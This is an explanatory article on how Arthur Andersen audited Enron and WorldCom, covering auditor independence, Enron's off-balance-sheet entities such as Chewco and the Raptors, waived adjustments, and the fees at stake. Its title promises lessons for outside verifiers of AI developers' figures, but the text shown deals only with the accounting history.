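# Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron and WorldCom, and what they imply for paid verifiers of AI developers' figures

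## What does an outside auditor do, and when is one independent?

Arthur Andersen was a Chicago accounting firm and, until 2002, one of the "Big Five" that audited most large American companies. It approved accounts that badly misstated the finances of two clients, the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, which filed for bankruptcy within eight months of each other. Both had paid Andersen more for consulting and other services than for the audit, so the two cases became standard evidence in an old dispute about whether outsiders can trust an auditor paid by the company it audits. The same dispute now extends to the outside bodies that check what AI developers report about their models.

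A US company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts, which its own managers prepare. The outside auditor is a separate accounting firm that examines the accounts and signs an opinion on whether they are fair. After Enron collapsed, Andersen pointed to this division of work, writing in Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002) that the auditor's role is "to express an opinion on the financial statements prepared by the ...".

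### What the auditor signs

Andersen gave Enron "unqualified" opinions, meaning opinions without reservations. In them, Andersen stated that Enron's accounts presented the company fairly, in all material respects, under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rules for company accounts. It also stated that it had followed generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS), the profession's rules for audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, later found both claims false in *In the Matter of Michael Odom, CPA* (2008), a settled order against an Andersen partner who neither admitted nor denied the findings.

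The word "material" limits the auditor's promise to errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions, so an auditor can sign accounts that contain small ones. "Fairly" means more than following the rules. In 1969 a federal appeals court held in *U.S. v. Simon* that compliance with GAAP may be evidence of good faith but is not conclusive, because the critical test is whether the accounts as a whole fairly present the company's position. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites that ruling.

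Generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) require the auditor to plan the work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or from fraud, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Melvin Dick, CPA* (2008), its order against the partner who led the last WorldCom audit. An auditor therefore cannot claim that looking for fraud was never part of the job. But missing a fraud does not by itself prove that the audit was bad. Judging the audit requires knowing what the auditor tested and which warning signs were visible. An auditor who signs an opinion is also not vouching for the company's prospects or its share price.

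People who had never met a manager of Enron or WorldCom relied on their auditors' signatures. Nearly half of American households had money in the stock market in 2000, according to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule issued that year. Federal law requires, or lets the SEC require, that independent accountants audit the accounts companies file. The SEC calls auditors "gatekeepers" to the securities markets because of this role, which gives them a valuable franchise as well as a public duty. Lenders and credit rating agencies read the accounts too. Enron needed large lines of credit to run its energy trading, and its managers worked to make the accounts fit the rating agencies' criteria.

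Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but some readers of financial statements expected more. John Whitehead, a retired chairman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, told the SEC that investors had every right to "depend absolutely" on the integrity of those statements.

### Who chose the auditor, and who paid

The company under audit chose and paid its auditor. In 2001, management did both in practice, although the audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor) formally stood between management and the auditor.

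Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. The committee approved Enron's accounts and formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year. Yet the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Jaedicke "rarely" had contact with Andersen outside official meetings, that the other members it interviewed never did, and that none of them had ever telephoned the firm. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. The directors said they had not known, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. They also had some warning about the accounts, since the audit committee heard as early as February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits".

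At the subcommittee's hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, adding, "They would not last very long if they did that." Yet his own committee was supposed to make such an admission safe. The subcommittee recommended that every audit committee's charter require it to hire and fire the outside auditor, and Congress wrote that power into law the same summer.

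### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when no outside interest or relationship biases its judgement. The SEC describes this as a mental state of objectivity and lack of bias. Because nobody can inspect a mental state, the SEC also applies a test of appearance. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the auditor is not capable of impartial judgement. Critics worried that regulators would apply this test subjectively. SEC staff replied that the "reasonable investor" is a common standard in securities law, and that the rule does not depend on what just anyone might suspect.

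An auditor with a large consulting contract can look compromised even if it judges honestly, and an auditor can be biased without having any visible ties to the client. The Supreme Court explained why appearance matters in a passage that the SEC relies on. It said that the public must perceive accounts as accurate, in addition to their being accurate, and that an audit may lose its value once investors see the auditor as the client's advocate.

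The international code of ethics for accountants sorts the threats to independence into five kinds:

- Self-interest: the auditor stands to lose money by objecting. Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients.
- Self-review: the auditor checks its own work. Andersen advised Enron on the design of the Raptors, a group of off-the-books entities, and then audited accounts that depended on them.
- Advocacy: the auditor argues the client's case, say in a tax dispute, and then has to judge the same claim in the accounts.
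- Familiarity: long acquaintance dulls suspicion. Stephen Goddard, the head of Andersen's Houston office, had earlier led the Enron team himself.
- Intimidation: the client threatens, openly or not, to hire another firm unless the auditor gives way.

None of this banned non-audit services, which are the consulting, tax, internal audit and other work that an audit firm sells to a company it audits. Management advisory and similar work had grown from 13 percent of the largest firms' revenue in 1981 to about half by 2000. The SEC considered a total ban that year, received almost 3,000 comment letters on its proposals, and settled for a list of services that an auditor could not sell to a company it audited and still count as independent. It also required most public companies to disclose what other services they bought from their auditors. The new limits on internal audit work, in which the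 firm helps to run the company's own checks, did not take effect until August 2002.

In 2001 the rules still allowed Andersen to serve Enron as outside auditor, internal auditor and consultant at once. Enron called the arrangement "an integrated audit". Jaedicke saw a significant benefit in having Andersen's people help with complex transactions from the start. Only one director, Lord Wakeham, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had worried about Andersen being too close to management. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea" at the hearing.

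### Two ways to test the accounts

If a company reports that it bought $100 million of equipment last year, the auditor can pick some of those purchases, read the suppliers' invoices and inspect the machines. This is a substantive test, a direct check of a transaction or balance against documents or outside evidence. The auditor can instead study the company's own safeguards, such as a rule that a manager must approve each purchase and someone else must make the payment, and sample the paperwork to see whether staff followed them. An audit that relies mainly on such safeguards is a controls-based audit.

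Most audits mix the two. If the controls seem to work, the auditor lowers the estimate of "control risk", the chance that the company's own checks would let a material error through, and plans less substantive testing. GAAS allowed this reduction, which saves a great deal of labour when a company has millions of transactions.

The known weakness of internal controls is that senior managers can override them. A purchase-approval form constrains a clerk much more than it constrains a finance chief, who can order a new ledger entry after the clerks have finished. Controls therefore protect least against fraud by senior managers, and an auditor who has reason to suspect those managers needs to test the figures directly. The SEC faulted Andersen's WorldCom team for setting control risk below the maximum based on its tests of controls, and then testing the balances too little.

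### How Andersen organised an audit

Andersen worked through local offices, and the most important one for Enron was in Houston, where Enron was based. An engagement partner led each client's audit. David Duncan held that post for Enron from 1997 until December 2001, and the SEC (2008) described him in its complaint against him as "ultimately responsible" for the decisions behind the audit opinion. Melvin Dick was the lead partner for WorldCom's 2001 audit, and his job was to plan its scope, oversee the staff and review their work.

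Other partners were there to catch an engagement partner's mistakes. A concurring partner gave the team's main judgements a second review. According to the SEC, Michael Lowther did this for Enron from the 1997 accounts onward. Each region also had a practice director, Michael Odom for the Gulf Coast, with authority to oversee how a team resolved difficult questions with a client. Andersen's manual normally required consultation on any significant or unusual issue and on any matter of judgement. But, as the SEC noted in its order against Odom, the extent of the practice director's involvement depended on the engagement team's own risk assessment, so the team had some control over how closely it was supervised.

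Andersen kept both Enron and WorldCom as clients even though its own audit teams rated them as "maximum" risk. The Enron team consistently gave that rating in a risk document it filled in each year, which fed into Andersen's decision on whether to keep the client. The WorldCom team gave the same rating for 2000 and 2001, raising the 2001 score by hand from "high".

Andersen had an internal unit of experts for hard accounting questions, the Professional Standards Group (PSG), which "advises Andersen auditors on complicated matters", according to *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*, a Fox News report from the firm's later trial. It is unclear how much weight its advice carried. A 2002 opinion piece in the Journal of Accountancy called Andersen the only national firm that let a local office override its head office on accounting policy, but the piece relied on press coverage, and the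 comparison with other firms needs better evidence.

### The two collapses

Andersen audited Enron from 1985 until January 2002. It became WorldCom's auditor in 1989, according to *WorldCom* (Lyke and Jickling, 2002), a briefing for Congress that is also the source for the WorldCom dates below. Accounting failures usually become public through a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

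| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2001 | Enron discloses a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, the owners' stake in the company, because of an accounting error over the Raptors |
| 8 November 2001 | Enron restates its accounts for earlier years |
| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| January 2002 | Andersen's engagement as Enron's auditor ends |
| 22 April 2002 | Enron announces that its accounts are unreliable and that it may have to write down its assets by up to $24 billion |
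| 16 May 2002 | WorldCom replaces Andersen with KPMG, another Big Five firm |
| 25 June 2002 | WorldCom announces that it overstated earnings by more than $3.8 billion in 2001 and the first quarter of 2002 |
| 21 July 2002 | WorldCom files for bankruptcy with $103.8 billion in reported assets, against $63.4 billion for Enron, the largest US bankruptcy up to then |
| 8 August 2002 | WorldCom admits to a further $3.8 billion of manipulation, in its accounts for 1999 to 2001 |

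A federal grand jury indicted Andersen in March 2002 for obstruction of justice over the shredding of Enron documents, and a trial jury convicted the firm on 15 June. On 31 August, Andersen gave up its licences and its right to audit public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then only about 200 of Andersen's 28,000 employees remained.

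## What was wrong with the Enron accounts that Andersen approved?

Enron's published accounts left out debts that the rules required it to show, and they reported profits that depended on the price of its own shares. The errors mostly involved special purpose entities (SPEs), separate entities that a company sets up for a narrow purpose. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) traced the main transactions for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*, known as the Powers Report.

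### Why Enron wanted debt off its balance sheet

In the late 1990s Enron was buying and building pipelines, power plants and other assets that needed a lot of money at the start and would earn little for years. Borrowing more would have threatened the credit rating on which its energy trading depended. Selling new shares would have lowered earnings per share, because small early profits would have been divided among more shares.

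Enron and outside investors put money into separate entities, which did their own borrowing. If Enron could treat such an entity as an investment, Enron's balance sheet (the statement of what a company owns and owes) showed only its stake in the entity, not the entity's debts. This made the ratios that rating agencies and share analysts watched look healthier.

Accounting rules allowed this within limits. They presumed consolidation, meaning that a company includes the other entity's assets, debts and results in its own accounts. A sponsor could leave an SPE out only if the SPE met two conditions:

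- **Outside equity.** An owner independent of the sponsor had to supply equity, the money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. It had to come to at least 3 percent of the SPE's total capital and stay at risk for the whole life of the deal.
- **Outside control.** The independent owner, and not the sponsor, had to control the SPE.

The SEC's staff treated 3 percent as a minimum, and a riskier entity might need more. Money did not count as at risk if anyone had guaranteed its return. The test was still generous, because a sponsor could keep $97 million of debt off its books if an independent investor put in $3 million and held control.

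### Chewco and the missing equity

Chewco Investments failed the 3 percent test by an amount that was tiny for a company of Enron's size. Chewco was connected to JEDI, a partnership that Enron formed in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares, and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. Because the partners shared control, Enron did not consolidate JEDI.

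In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership, and agreed to buy out CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. JEDI then needed a new outside partner, or Enron would have to include JEDI's debts on its own balance sheet. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to manage the new partner himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Fastow, managed it instead.

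Chewco had no equity when it bought the JEDI stake in November 1997. It paid with bank loans that Enron guaranteed in full, and Enron planned to fix the structure by the end of the year. On 30 December Chewco replaced those loans with a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank that Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI, and $11.49 million of what the parties called equity.

Enron and Kopper had looked for outside investors and found none. Kopper and an associate, William Dodson, put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million. In the paperwork, the bank's money took the form of "certificates" that paid a "yield", so that Barclays could treat it as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual in SPE financing at the time. But Barclays also required the two entities that received its money to keep cash in reserve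 accounts and pledge them to the bank as security. JEDI wired the cash on the day the deal closed.

That cash spoiled the calculation, which the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, a disciplinary case against seven Andersen accountants, also sets out:

- Equity that the rule required: 3 percent of $383 million, or $11.49 million.
- Equity that the cash reserves protected: about $6.58 million.
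- Equity still at risk: about $4.9 million, or 1.3 percent.

Even 1.3 percent is generous, because it accepts the bank's money as equity and counts Kopper's stake as independent. The total came to exactly 3 percent, so without the money from Kopper, an Enron employee, Chewco would have missed the threshold even if Barclays had asked for no reserves. Kopper and Dodson's money was not at risk for long either. On 8 January 1998 Chewco paid a management fee of $141,438, more than they had put in, to the entity through which they owned most of their stake.

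Kopper's role also raised the question of whether Enron controlled Chewco. He ran Chewco's general partner, and under the accounting rules a general partner is presumed to control the partnership. In December 1997 he transferred his interest in the limited partner to Dodson, and a new agreement put modest limits on the general partner's powers. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have been enough to overcome that presumption, though they called the issue "not free from doubt". They also doubted that control by Kopper, who was not a senior officer of Enron, would count as control by Enron.

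The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy went further, alleging that Enron controlled Chewco through Kopper. It also alleged that Enron controlled JEDI in any case, since Chewco had no say over JEDI's existing investments and could remove Enron as general partner only for cause, such as fraud. These allegations are not findings. But failing either condition was enough, so the missing equity alone meant that Enron should have included Chewco, and JEDI with it, in its accounts from November 1997.

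Roughly $7 million from a genuine outside investor might have satisfied the 3 percent test. Without that money, Enron later had to add $711 million of debt to its 1997 accounts. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the failure to raise it was due to carelessness or to people putting their own interests ahead of Enron's, because Kopper, Andersen and others declined to discuss it with them.

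JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares, and Enron reported part of their rise in value as income, although a company generally may not count gains on its own stock as profit. Andersen's working papers show $126 million of this income for the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell in early 2001, Enron left out its share of the loss, about $90 million. Enron's accountants said Andersen had told them not to record the decreases because Enron was not recording the increases. Powers and colleagues could not reconcile that advice with the income Enron had already booked.

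### The restated figures

In November 2001 Enron announced that it would consolidate Chewco and JEDI back to 1997. It did the same from 1999 for Swap Sub, an entity from a later deal with one of Fastow's partnerships. Powers and colleagues give the effect for each year, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Reduction as a share | Debt added | Reduction in shareholders' equity |
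|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 27% | 711 | 258 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 19% | 561 | 391 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 28% | 685 | 710 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 10% | 628 | 754 |

The debt figures are balances, so adding them up would count the same borrowing several times. The income figures total $508 million over the four years, about a fifth of the income Enron had reported.

### The LJM partnerships

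Chewco seems to have been the first SPE run by an employee that Enron's finance group used to keep a large partnership off the books. In 1999 Fastow, by then chief financial officer, set up two more partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. With the board's approval, he managed both while keeping his job at Enron. The partnerships did more than 20 deals with Enron, and Fastow made at least $30 million from them.

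In some of these deals, Enron sold assets to get them off its balance sheet before a quarter ended. It bought back five of seven assets that it sold to the partnerships in late 1999, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. If Enron had promised in advance to protect them from loss, it had kept the risk and probably should not have recorded a sale. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of such promises in three deals, but also plausible innocent explanations for some of the repurchases.

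The other deals were supposed to be hedges. In an ordinary hedge, a company pays a creditworthy outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron had a strong reason to hedge its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. It had bought them for $10 million, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron could not sell them until the end of the year, and every move in their price changed its reported profit. Hedging so large a stake with an outsider would have been prohibitively expensive, and it might not have been possible at all.

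So Enron transferred some of its own shares to LJM1, which passed part of them to Swap Sub. Swap Sub promised to buy the Rhythms shares at a fixed price if Enron asked. It started with about $84 million in cash and restricted Enron stock, against a promise valued at $104 million, so it had negative equity on its first day. Andersen nevertheless accepted that Swap Sub passed the 3 percent test, and told Congress in December 2001 that this had been an error. The error may have arisen because some of Andersen's calculations valued the Enron shares as if Swap Sub could sell them freely.

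### How the Raptors worked

The Raptors were four SPEs that Enron and LJM2 set up in 2000 to repeat the Rhythms idea on a larger scale. Raptor I, whose legal name was Talon, shows the design:

1. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash. Enron put in its own stock, and rights to receive more of it, with a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell or hedge the stock for three years, so the parties valued it at about 35 percent less. In return Enron took a promissory note and a stake in Talon.
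2. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at a fixed price. This was a bet by Enron that its own shares would fall. Talon handed LJM2 $41 million, so LJM2 had recovered its money and made $11 million before any hedging began. On paper, LJM2's $30 million of outside equity was still there.
3. Talon then agreed to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain Enron investments, and to receive any rise.
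4. When those investments fell, Enron recorded the loss. It also recorded an equal gain, because Talon now owed it that amount, and reported profit barely moved.

Talon had almost nothing to pay with except Enron's stock. Enron calculated that Talon could absorb about $217 million of losses, made up of $30 million from LJM2 and the $187 million discount on the stock, which Enron assumed Talon could recover by selling the stock at full price. Enron could not report a rise in its own stock as profit, but as long as the share price held up, the arrangement let it use that rise to cover losses elsewhere, even though no outsider had taken on the risk.

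Enron's directors had a chance to notice this. Notes from the finance committee's May 2000 meeting describe the plan: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". According to the report's chapter on the board, a hedge without a transfer of risk "is not a meaningful concept" (reprinted for a law school class in Baird and Picker, 2002, *Enron*). Management had also told the committee that Andersen was comfortable with the deal.

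Enron and LJM2 also dated many of Talon's hedges 3 August 2000, although they finalized them in mid-September. One covered Avici Systems, a technology company whose shares had peaked at $162.50 on 3 August and fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why the parties chose 3 August, but they note that LJM2 had already received its profit and so had little reason to object.

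### Why the hedges failed

The design could not survive a fall in Enron's shares and its investments at the same time, which happened in late 2000. In October of that year, Enron promised to compensate Talon if Enron's shares dropped below $81, so it was now insuring its own insurer. The promise also undercut the reason for the 35 percent discount, which was that Talon could not protect itself against a fall in the shares.

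Raptor III was even weaker. It held rights to shares in The New Power Company, an electricity retailer that Enron had created, and was meant to cover losses on those same shares. Whenever the share price fell, it therefore owed more and had less to pay with. New Power's shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November.

By the end of December the Raptors owed Enron about $500 million, and Raptors I and III did not have enough to pay. Enron should have recorded a loss, but it had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days, until after the year had ended. In March 2001 it gave the Raptors rights to more than $800 million more of Enron stock, which let it report a loss of $36.6 million for the quarter instead of $504 million. Enron's shares kept falling, and in September it closed the Raptors and took a charge of $710 million before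 tax ($544 million after tax).

Powers and colleagues worked out what Enron would have earned without the Raptors. The figures are pre-tax, in millions of dollars, and leave out the final $710 million charge:

| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| Fourth quarter 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| First quarter 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 530 | 490 |
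| Third quarter 2001 | −210 | −461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

More than two thirds of Enron's reported earnings came from the Raptors. They turned a loss into a profit in the last quarter of 2000, which Andersen covered in its final completed annual audit of Enron.

### Counting an IOU as an asset

A separate and much simpler mistake inflated Enron's equity by $1 billion. When a company sells new shares for cash, its assets and its shareholders' equity both rise. If the buyer gives only a promissory note, the company has not yet received any cash. Enron should have subtracted such notes from equity, so that the share sales had no net effect on it. Otherwise a company could raise its reported equity just by issuing shares to a friendly entity in exchange for an IOU.

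Enron recorded a $172 million note from Talon as an asset in 2000, and did the same with $828 million of notes from Raptors II and IV in March 2001. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved the 2001 entries, but Andersen apparently disputed this.

Enron and Andersen found the error in August 2001. In October, Enron disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in equity, of which $1 billion came from correcting the error and the rest from closing the Raptors. Andersen and Enron's accounting staff at first agreed that the error was not material and that Enron did not need to restate its earlier accounts. They included the correction in a restatement only in November, when other errors had forced one.

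### The adjustments that Andersen waived

Andersen had been lenient about materiality before. An auditor who finds errors proposes adjustments, and if the client refuses to make them, the auditor must decide whether the errors are small enough that it can sign the accounts anyway. In the filing that announced the restatement, Enron (2001) said it would now include adjustments its auditors had proposed in earlier years but which had been treated as immaterial.

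For 1997, the errors that Andersen waived came to $51 million, almost half of Enron's reported net income of $105 million. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, defended the decision before Congress in December 2001. He said that large one-off charges had depressed profit that year, and that the audit team had compared the errors with "normalised" earnings, which left those charges out. The errors were less than 8 percent of normalised earnings.

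This argument has some merit. If errors were judged only against the current year's profit, any error at a company that broke even would be material, and Enron's profit of $703 million the next year suggests that its 1997 profit was a poor benchmark. But an auditor approves the accounts that the company publishes, and those showed a profit of $105 million. Investors would surely have cared whether the figure was $105 million or about half that. Using the larger denominator also avoided a dispute with the client.

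The waived errors were only some of those Enron later corrected. In its release on the restatement, Enron estimated that all the corrections together would cut net income by $96 million in 1997, leaving $9 million, and by $113 million in 1998, $250 million in 1999 and $132 million in 2000. These estimates cover both the waived adjustments and the consolidations, while the table of restated results covers only the consolidations. That explains only part of the gap between the two sets of figures. For 1997, the table's $28 million and the waived $51 million add up to $79 million, which is $17 million less than the estimate. For 1998, the estimate is lower than the table's figure even though it covers more.

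### What Andersen knew and what it did not

Andersen's responsibility varies from deal to deal. With the Raptors, Enron hid little of the basic design from Andersen. Andersen's accountants helped structure the entities, for about $1.3 million on top of the audit fee. Powers and colleagues say there is "no question" that the accountants could understand all the critical features. The accountants made Enron recalculate the 3 percent test each time a Raptor took on a new hedge. They also agreed that Enron could transfer its New Power holdings to Raptor III at $10.75 a share, although Enron had just told some of its employees to expect a public offering at $18 to $20. Andersen's own Professional Standards Group had objected to parts of the accounting.

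Andersen blamed its mistake in the Rhythms deal on its own team's judgement in valuing Swap Sub's assets and liabilities, not on missing documents.

Chewco is harder to judge. Berardino testified that Andersen had reviewed the deal in 1997 and knew that $11.4 million had come from "a large international financial institution", but did not know about the cash in the reserve accounts. Enron had recorded that arrangement in a letter agreement with Chewco, dated 30 December 1997 and signed by Kopper and an Enron officer. When Enron's staff found the papers in the autumn of 2001 and showed them to Andersen, the firm gave notice of "possible illegal acts" and agreed that Chewco had failed the test. One would expect an auditor to react this way if the information was new to it.

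Still, Andersen's working papers show that it knew JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million in 1997, and that it had traced the payments in JEDI's records. The $6.6 million for the reserve accounts came from those payments. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether the tracing should have led Andersen to the reserve accounts.

The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy alleged that Thomas Bauer, the partner in charge of the relevant part of the audit, had enough information to question Enron's treatment of Chewco even without the letter. According to the complaint, he knew that an Enron employee would have an interest in Chewco, and he had read a loan agreement that put Chewco's equity at exactly 3 percent. He also accepted Enron's claim that it had no access to Chewco's own documents, although agreements he had reviewed gave Enron that access. The board said that his team's working papers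 contained no record that the team had tested whether Enron could leave Chewco out of its accounts. If these allegations are right, Enron concealed the decisive document, but Bauer had already stopped asking for it.

Andersen probably did not know about some of the other problems. Fastow, Kopper and four other Enron employees took secret stakes in the profits from ending the Rhythms hedge, and a $25,000 investment by Fastow's family foundation returned $4.5 million in about two months. If Enron did promise to protect the LJM partnerships from losses, it left those promises out of the documents. There is also some evidence that Enron's staff labelled one payment in the 2001 buyout of Chewco "breakage costs" because the phrase was less likely to attract Andersen's attention.

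### The Powers Report and Andersen's reply

Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in its audits of Enron. They faulted it for approving the Raptors when it should have judged them objectively and stopped them. They also criticised it for what it did not tell the audit committee. An internal email had pointed to concerns at Andersen about how Enron described its deals with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, in February 2001, the engagement partner told the committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures and would give an unqualified opinion.

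Andersen replied one day after the report's date, in the statement that Accountancy Age published. Andersen said that Enron had withheld the side agreement on Chewco and that the report served the interests of Enron's board.

The board commissioned the report, and one of its three authors, Herbert Winokur, had been an Enron director since 1985 and chaired the finance committee that recommended Raptor I. The finding that the directors "reasonably relied" on Andersen clearly helped the board. But Winokur took no part in the passages that judge the board. The other two, William Powers and Raymond Troubh, had joined the board only after the events, and they found that it had failed in its oversight duties. Andersen showed the three men only some of its working papers and did not let them interview any of the staff who knew the deals, which limited what they could learn about its side.

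The complaint about the side agreement is stronger. Chewco and JEDI account for about $405 million of the $508 million that the consolidations cut from Enron's income, so if Enron hid the agreement, it hid the cause of most of that reduction. But the restatement corrected only part of what was wrong. It consolidated the entities that had failed the 3 percent test and fixed the error over the notes, but it did not reverse the $1.1 billion of earnings that Enron had recorded from the Raptors. Andersen could not blame those earnings on a missing document, because it had helped design the Raptors' hedges, which were backed only by Enron's own shares.

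## What did Andersen stand to lose if it lost Enron?

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, and people inside Andersen thought the figure could reach $100 million a year. Those fees gave the firm an obvious motive to approve accounts it should have rejected. But Andersen had many other large clients, and according to a well-known argument in economics, a firm of that size has too much to lose elsewhere to give in to any one client. This argument applies much better to Andersen as a whole than to the people in Houston who ran the Enron audit.

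### What Enron paid for

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put Andersen's fees from Enron for 2000 at about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Fees for other work had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. Enron's directors knew that Andersen did both. Andersen gave the audit committee a summary of its fees on 1 May 2000, the day management presented Raptor I to the finance committee. But several directors told the subcommittee that the fees were not important and that they had never considered whether Andersen might keep quiet about problems to avoid upsetting management or losing income.

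Only a small part of Andersen's fees from Enron was for advice on the entities that later discredited Enron's accounts. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. That work was spread over several years, so the yearly amount was small compared with $52 million. The $5.7 million probably included the $1.3 million bill for the Raptors, since LJM2 was Enron's partner in them. The Raptors added nearly $1.1 billion to Enron's reported earnings, so the bill came to about 12 cents for every $100 of profit that Andersen helped Enron report.

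If money did sway Andersen, the advice fees were probably not the main reason. Refusing to approve the Raptors would have cost the firm at most $1.3 million in Raptor fees. It might also have endangered the rest of the account, which was worth 40 times as much every year.

Enron's shareholders later sued, alleging that Andersen had structured illicit deals and falsely certified Enron's finances to win and keep its fees, according to a summary of the case by the lawyers Keyko and Gross. The shareholders made similar claims about the law firms and investment banks that worked for Enron. These were allegations, and the size of a fee shows only that a motive existed.

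### The integrated audit

Under the "integrated audit", Andersen was Enron's outside auditor, internal auditor and consultant, and these roles conflicted when it assessed Enron's internal controls. In May 2000 the engagement partner wrote to Enron that Andersen would examine management's claim that these controls were adequate. Internal auditing is normally one of a company's controls, so Andersen was partly assessing its own work. The Powers Report, in the chapter that Baird and Picker reprint, says that Enron applied its controls over Fastow's partnerships poorly and that Andersen did not point this out to the audit committee.

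Enron's directors also treated Andersen as a safeguard on deals that Andersen had helped to design. According to its minutes, the finance committee took Andersen's review into account when it considered LJM2 in October 1999. When management presented Raptor I the following May, it listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk and cited reviews by Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen as reducing it. But Andersen had advised Enron on the Raptors at every step, from the first design to the closure, so its review was hardly an outside check.

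The same problem came up again after Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the Raptors in August 2001. Enron hired its regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the deals. Enron and the lawyers agreed that the review would not question Andersen's accounting advice. The lawyers then showed Watkins's letters to Andersen partners and asked for their reactions, though the partners would have had to criticise their own work to agree with her. The lawyers reported that Enron and Andersen both acknowledged the accounting to be "creative and aggressive", but that nobody had reason to think it technically wrong.

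The case for the integrated audit was serious. An auditor who sees a deal before it closes can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, whereas one who sees it a year later may have to demand a restatement. An auditor who works with a company every day will also understand it better, but that helps only if the auditor is willing to object to a deal. Andersen understood the Raptors and approved them anyway.

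### From Andersen to Enron

Some of the Enron employees who dealt with Andersen's auditors had once worked for Andersen. Watkins spent eight years at the firm, in Houston and New York, before joining Enron's corporate finance group under Fastow in 1993. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, was also a former Andersen accountant. He was one of the two executives responsible for reviewing every deal with LJM2.

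This kind of move is common in accounting, and the client gains someone who knows both the rules and the company. But the auditor's staff may go easy on a former colleague whom they like and trust. They may also go easy on a company that could offer them a job. A junior auditor who hoped to work at Enron would have had a reason to please its managers apart from Andersen's fees.

*Enron Andersen*, a January 2002 memo of advice on audit committees, addressed both risks. It recommended a gap of at least three years after a person last worked on a company's account. It also said that former employees of the audit firm should never make up a significant part of the company's finance and accounting staff.

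The connections could also work against Enron. On 20 August 2001, two days before she met Lay, Watkins called a friend in Andersen's Houston office and described her concerns about the accounts. An employee without a friend at the audit firm might not have known whom to call. But by then Andersen had already completed a full year's audit that covered the Raptors.

### The meeting about keeping Enron

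Andersen reviewed each year whether to keep its clients. In early February 2001 a group of its executives discussed Enron, and on 6 February Duncan received an email about the decision. CNN/Money's *Andersen's 'wake-up call'* (2002) obtained the email and described the concerns in it:

- Enron's transactions with LJM, and whether the amounts were material to its income statement.
- How much Enron was keeping off its books.
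- Fastow's conflict of interest as the manager of LJM.
- Some of Enron's earnings, which the executives called "intelligent gambling".

Andersen later said the last phrase referred to a widely accepted kind of accounting that uses sophisticated models and assumptions about future events. That may be right, but the rest of the list is harder to explain away. It covers much of what Powers and colleagues criticised a year later, and Andersen's executives wrote it ten months before Enron went bankrupt.

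They decided to keep the client, on the grounds that Andersen had the right people and processes in place. CNN/Money reported that the $100 million in possible fees was "a primary consideration". Fox News (2015) was more cautious, saying the executives estimated at the meeting that fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that Andersen could manage the risks. The two accounts suggest different motives for discussing the fees. The executives may have seen them as a reason to keep Enron, or they may have raised them because a client that pays so much could make its auditor look dependent. Either way, they discussed how much Enron might be worth to the firm when they decided to keep it.

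Andersen told the press that the email recorded a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Berardino told an interviewer that he was not aware of the meeting's results, but that everyone involved had understood the risks and decided to go ahead.

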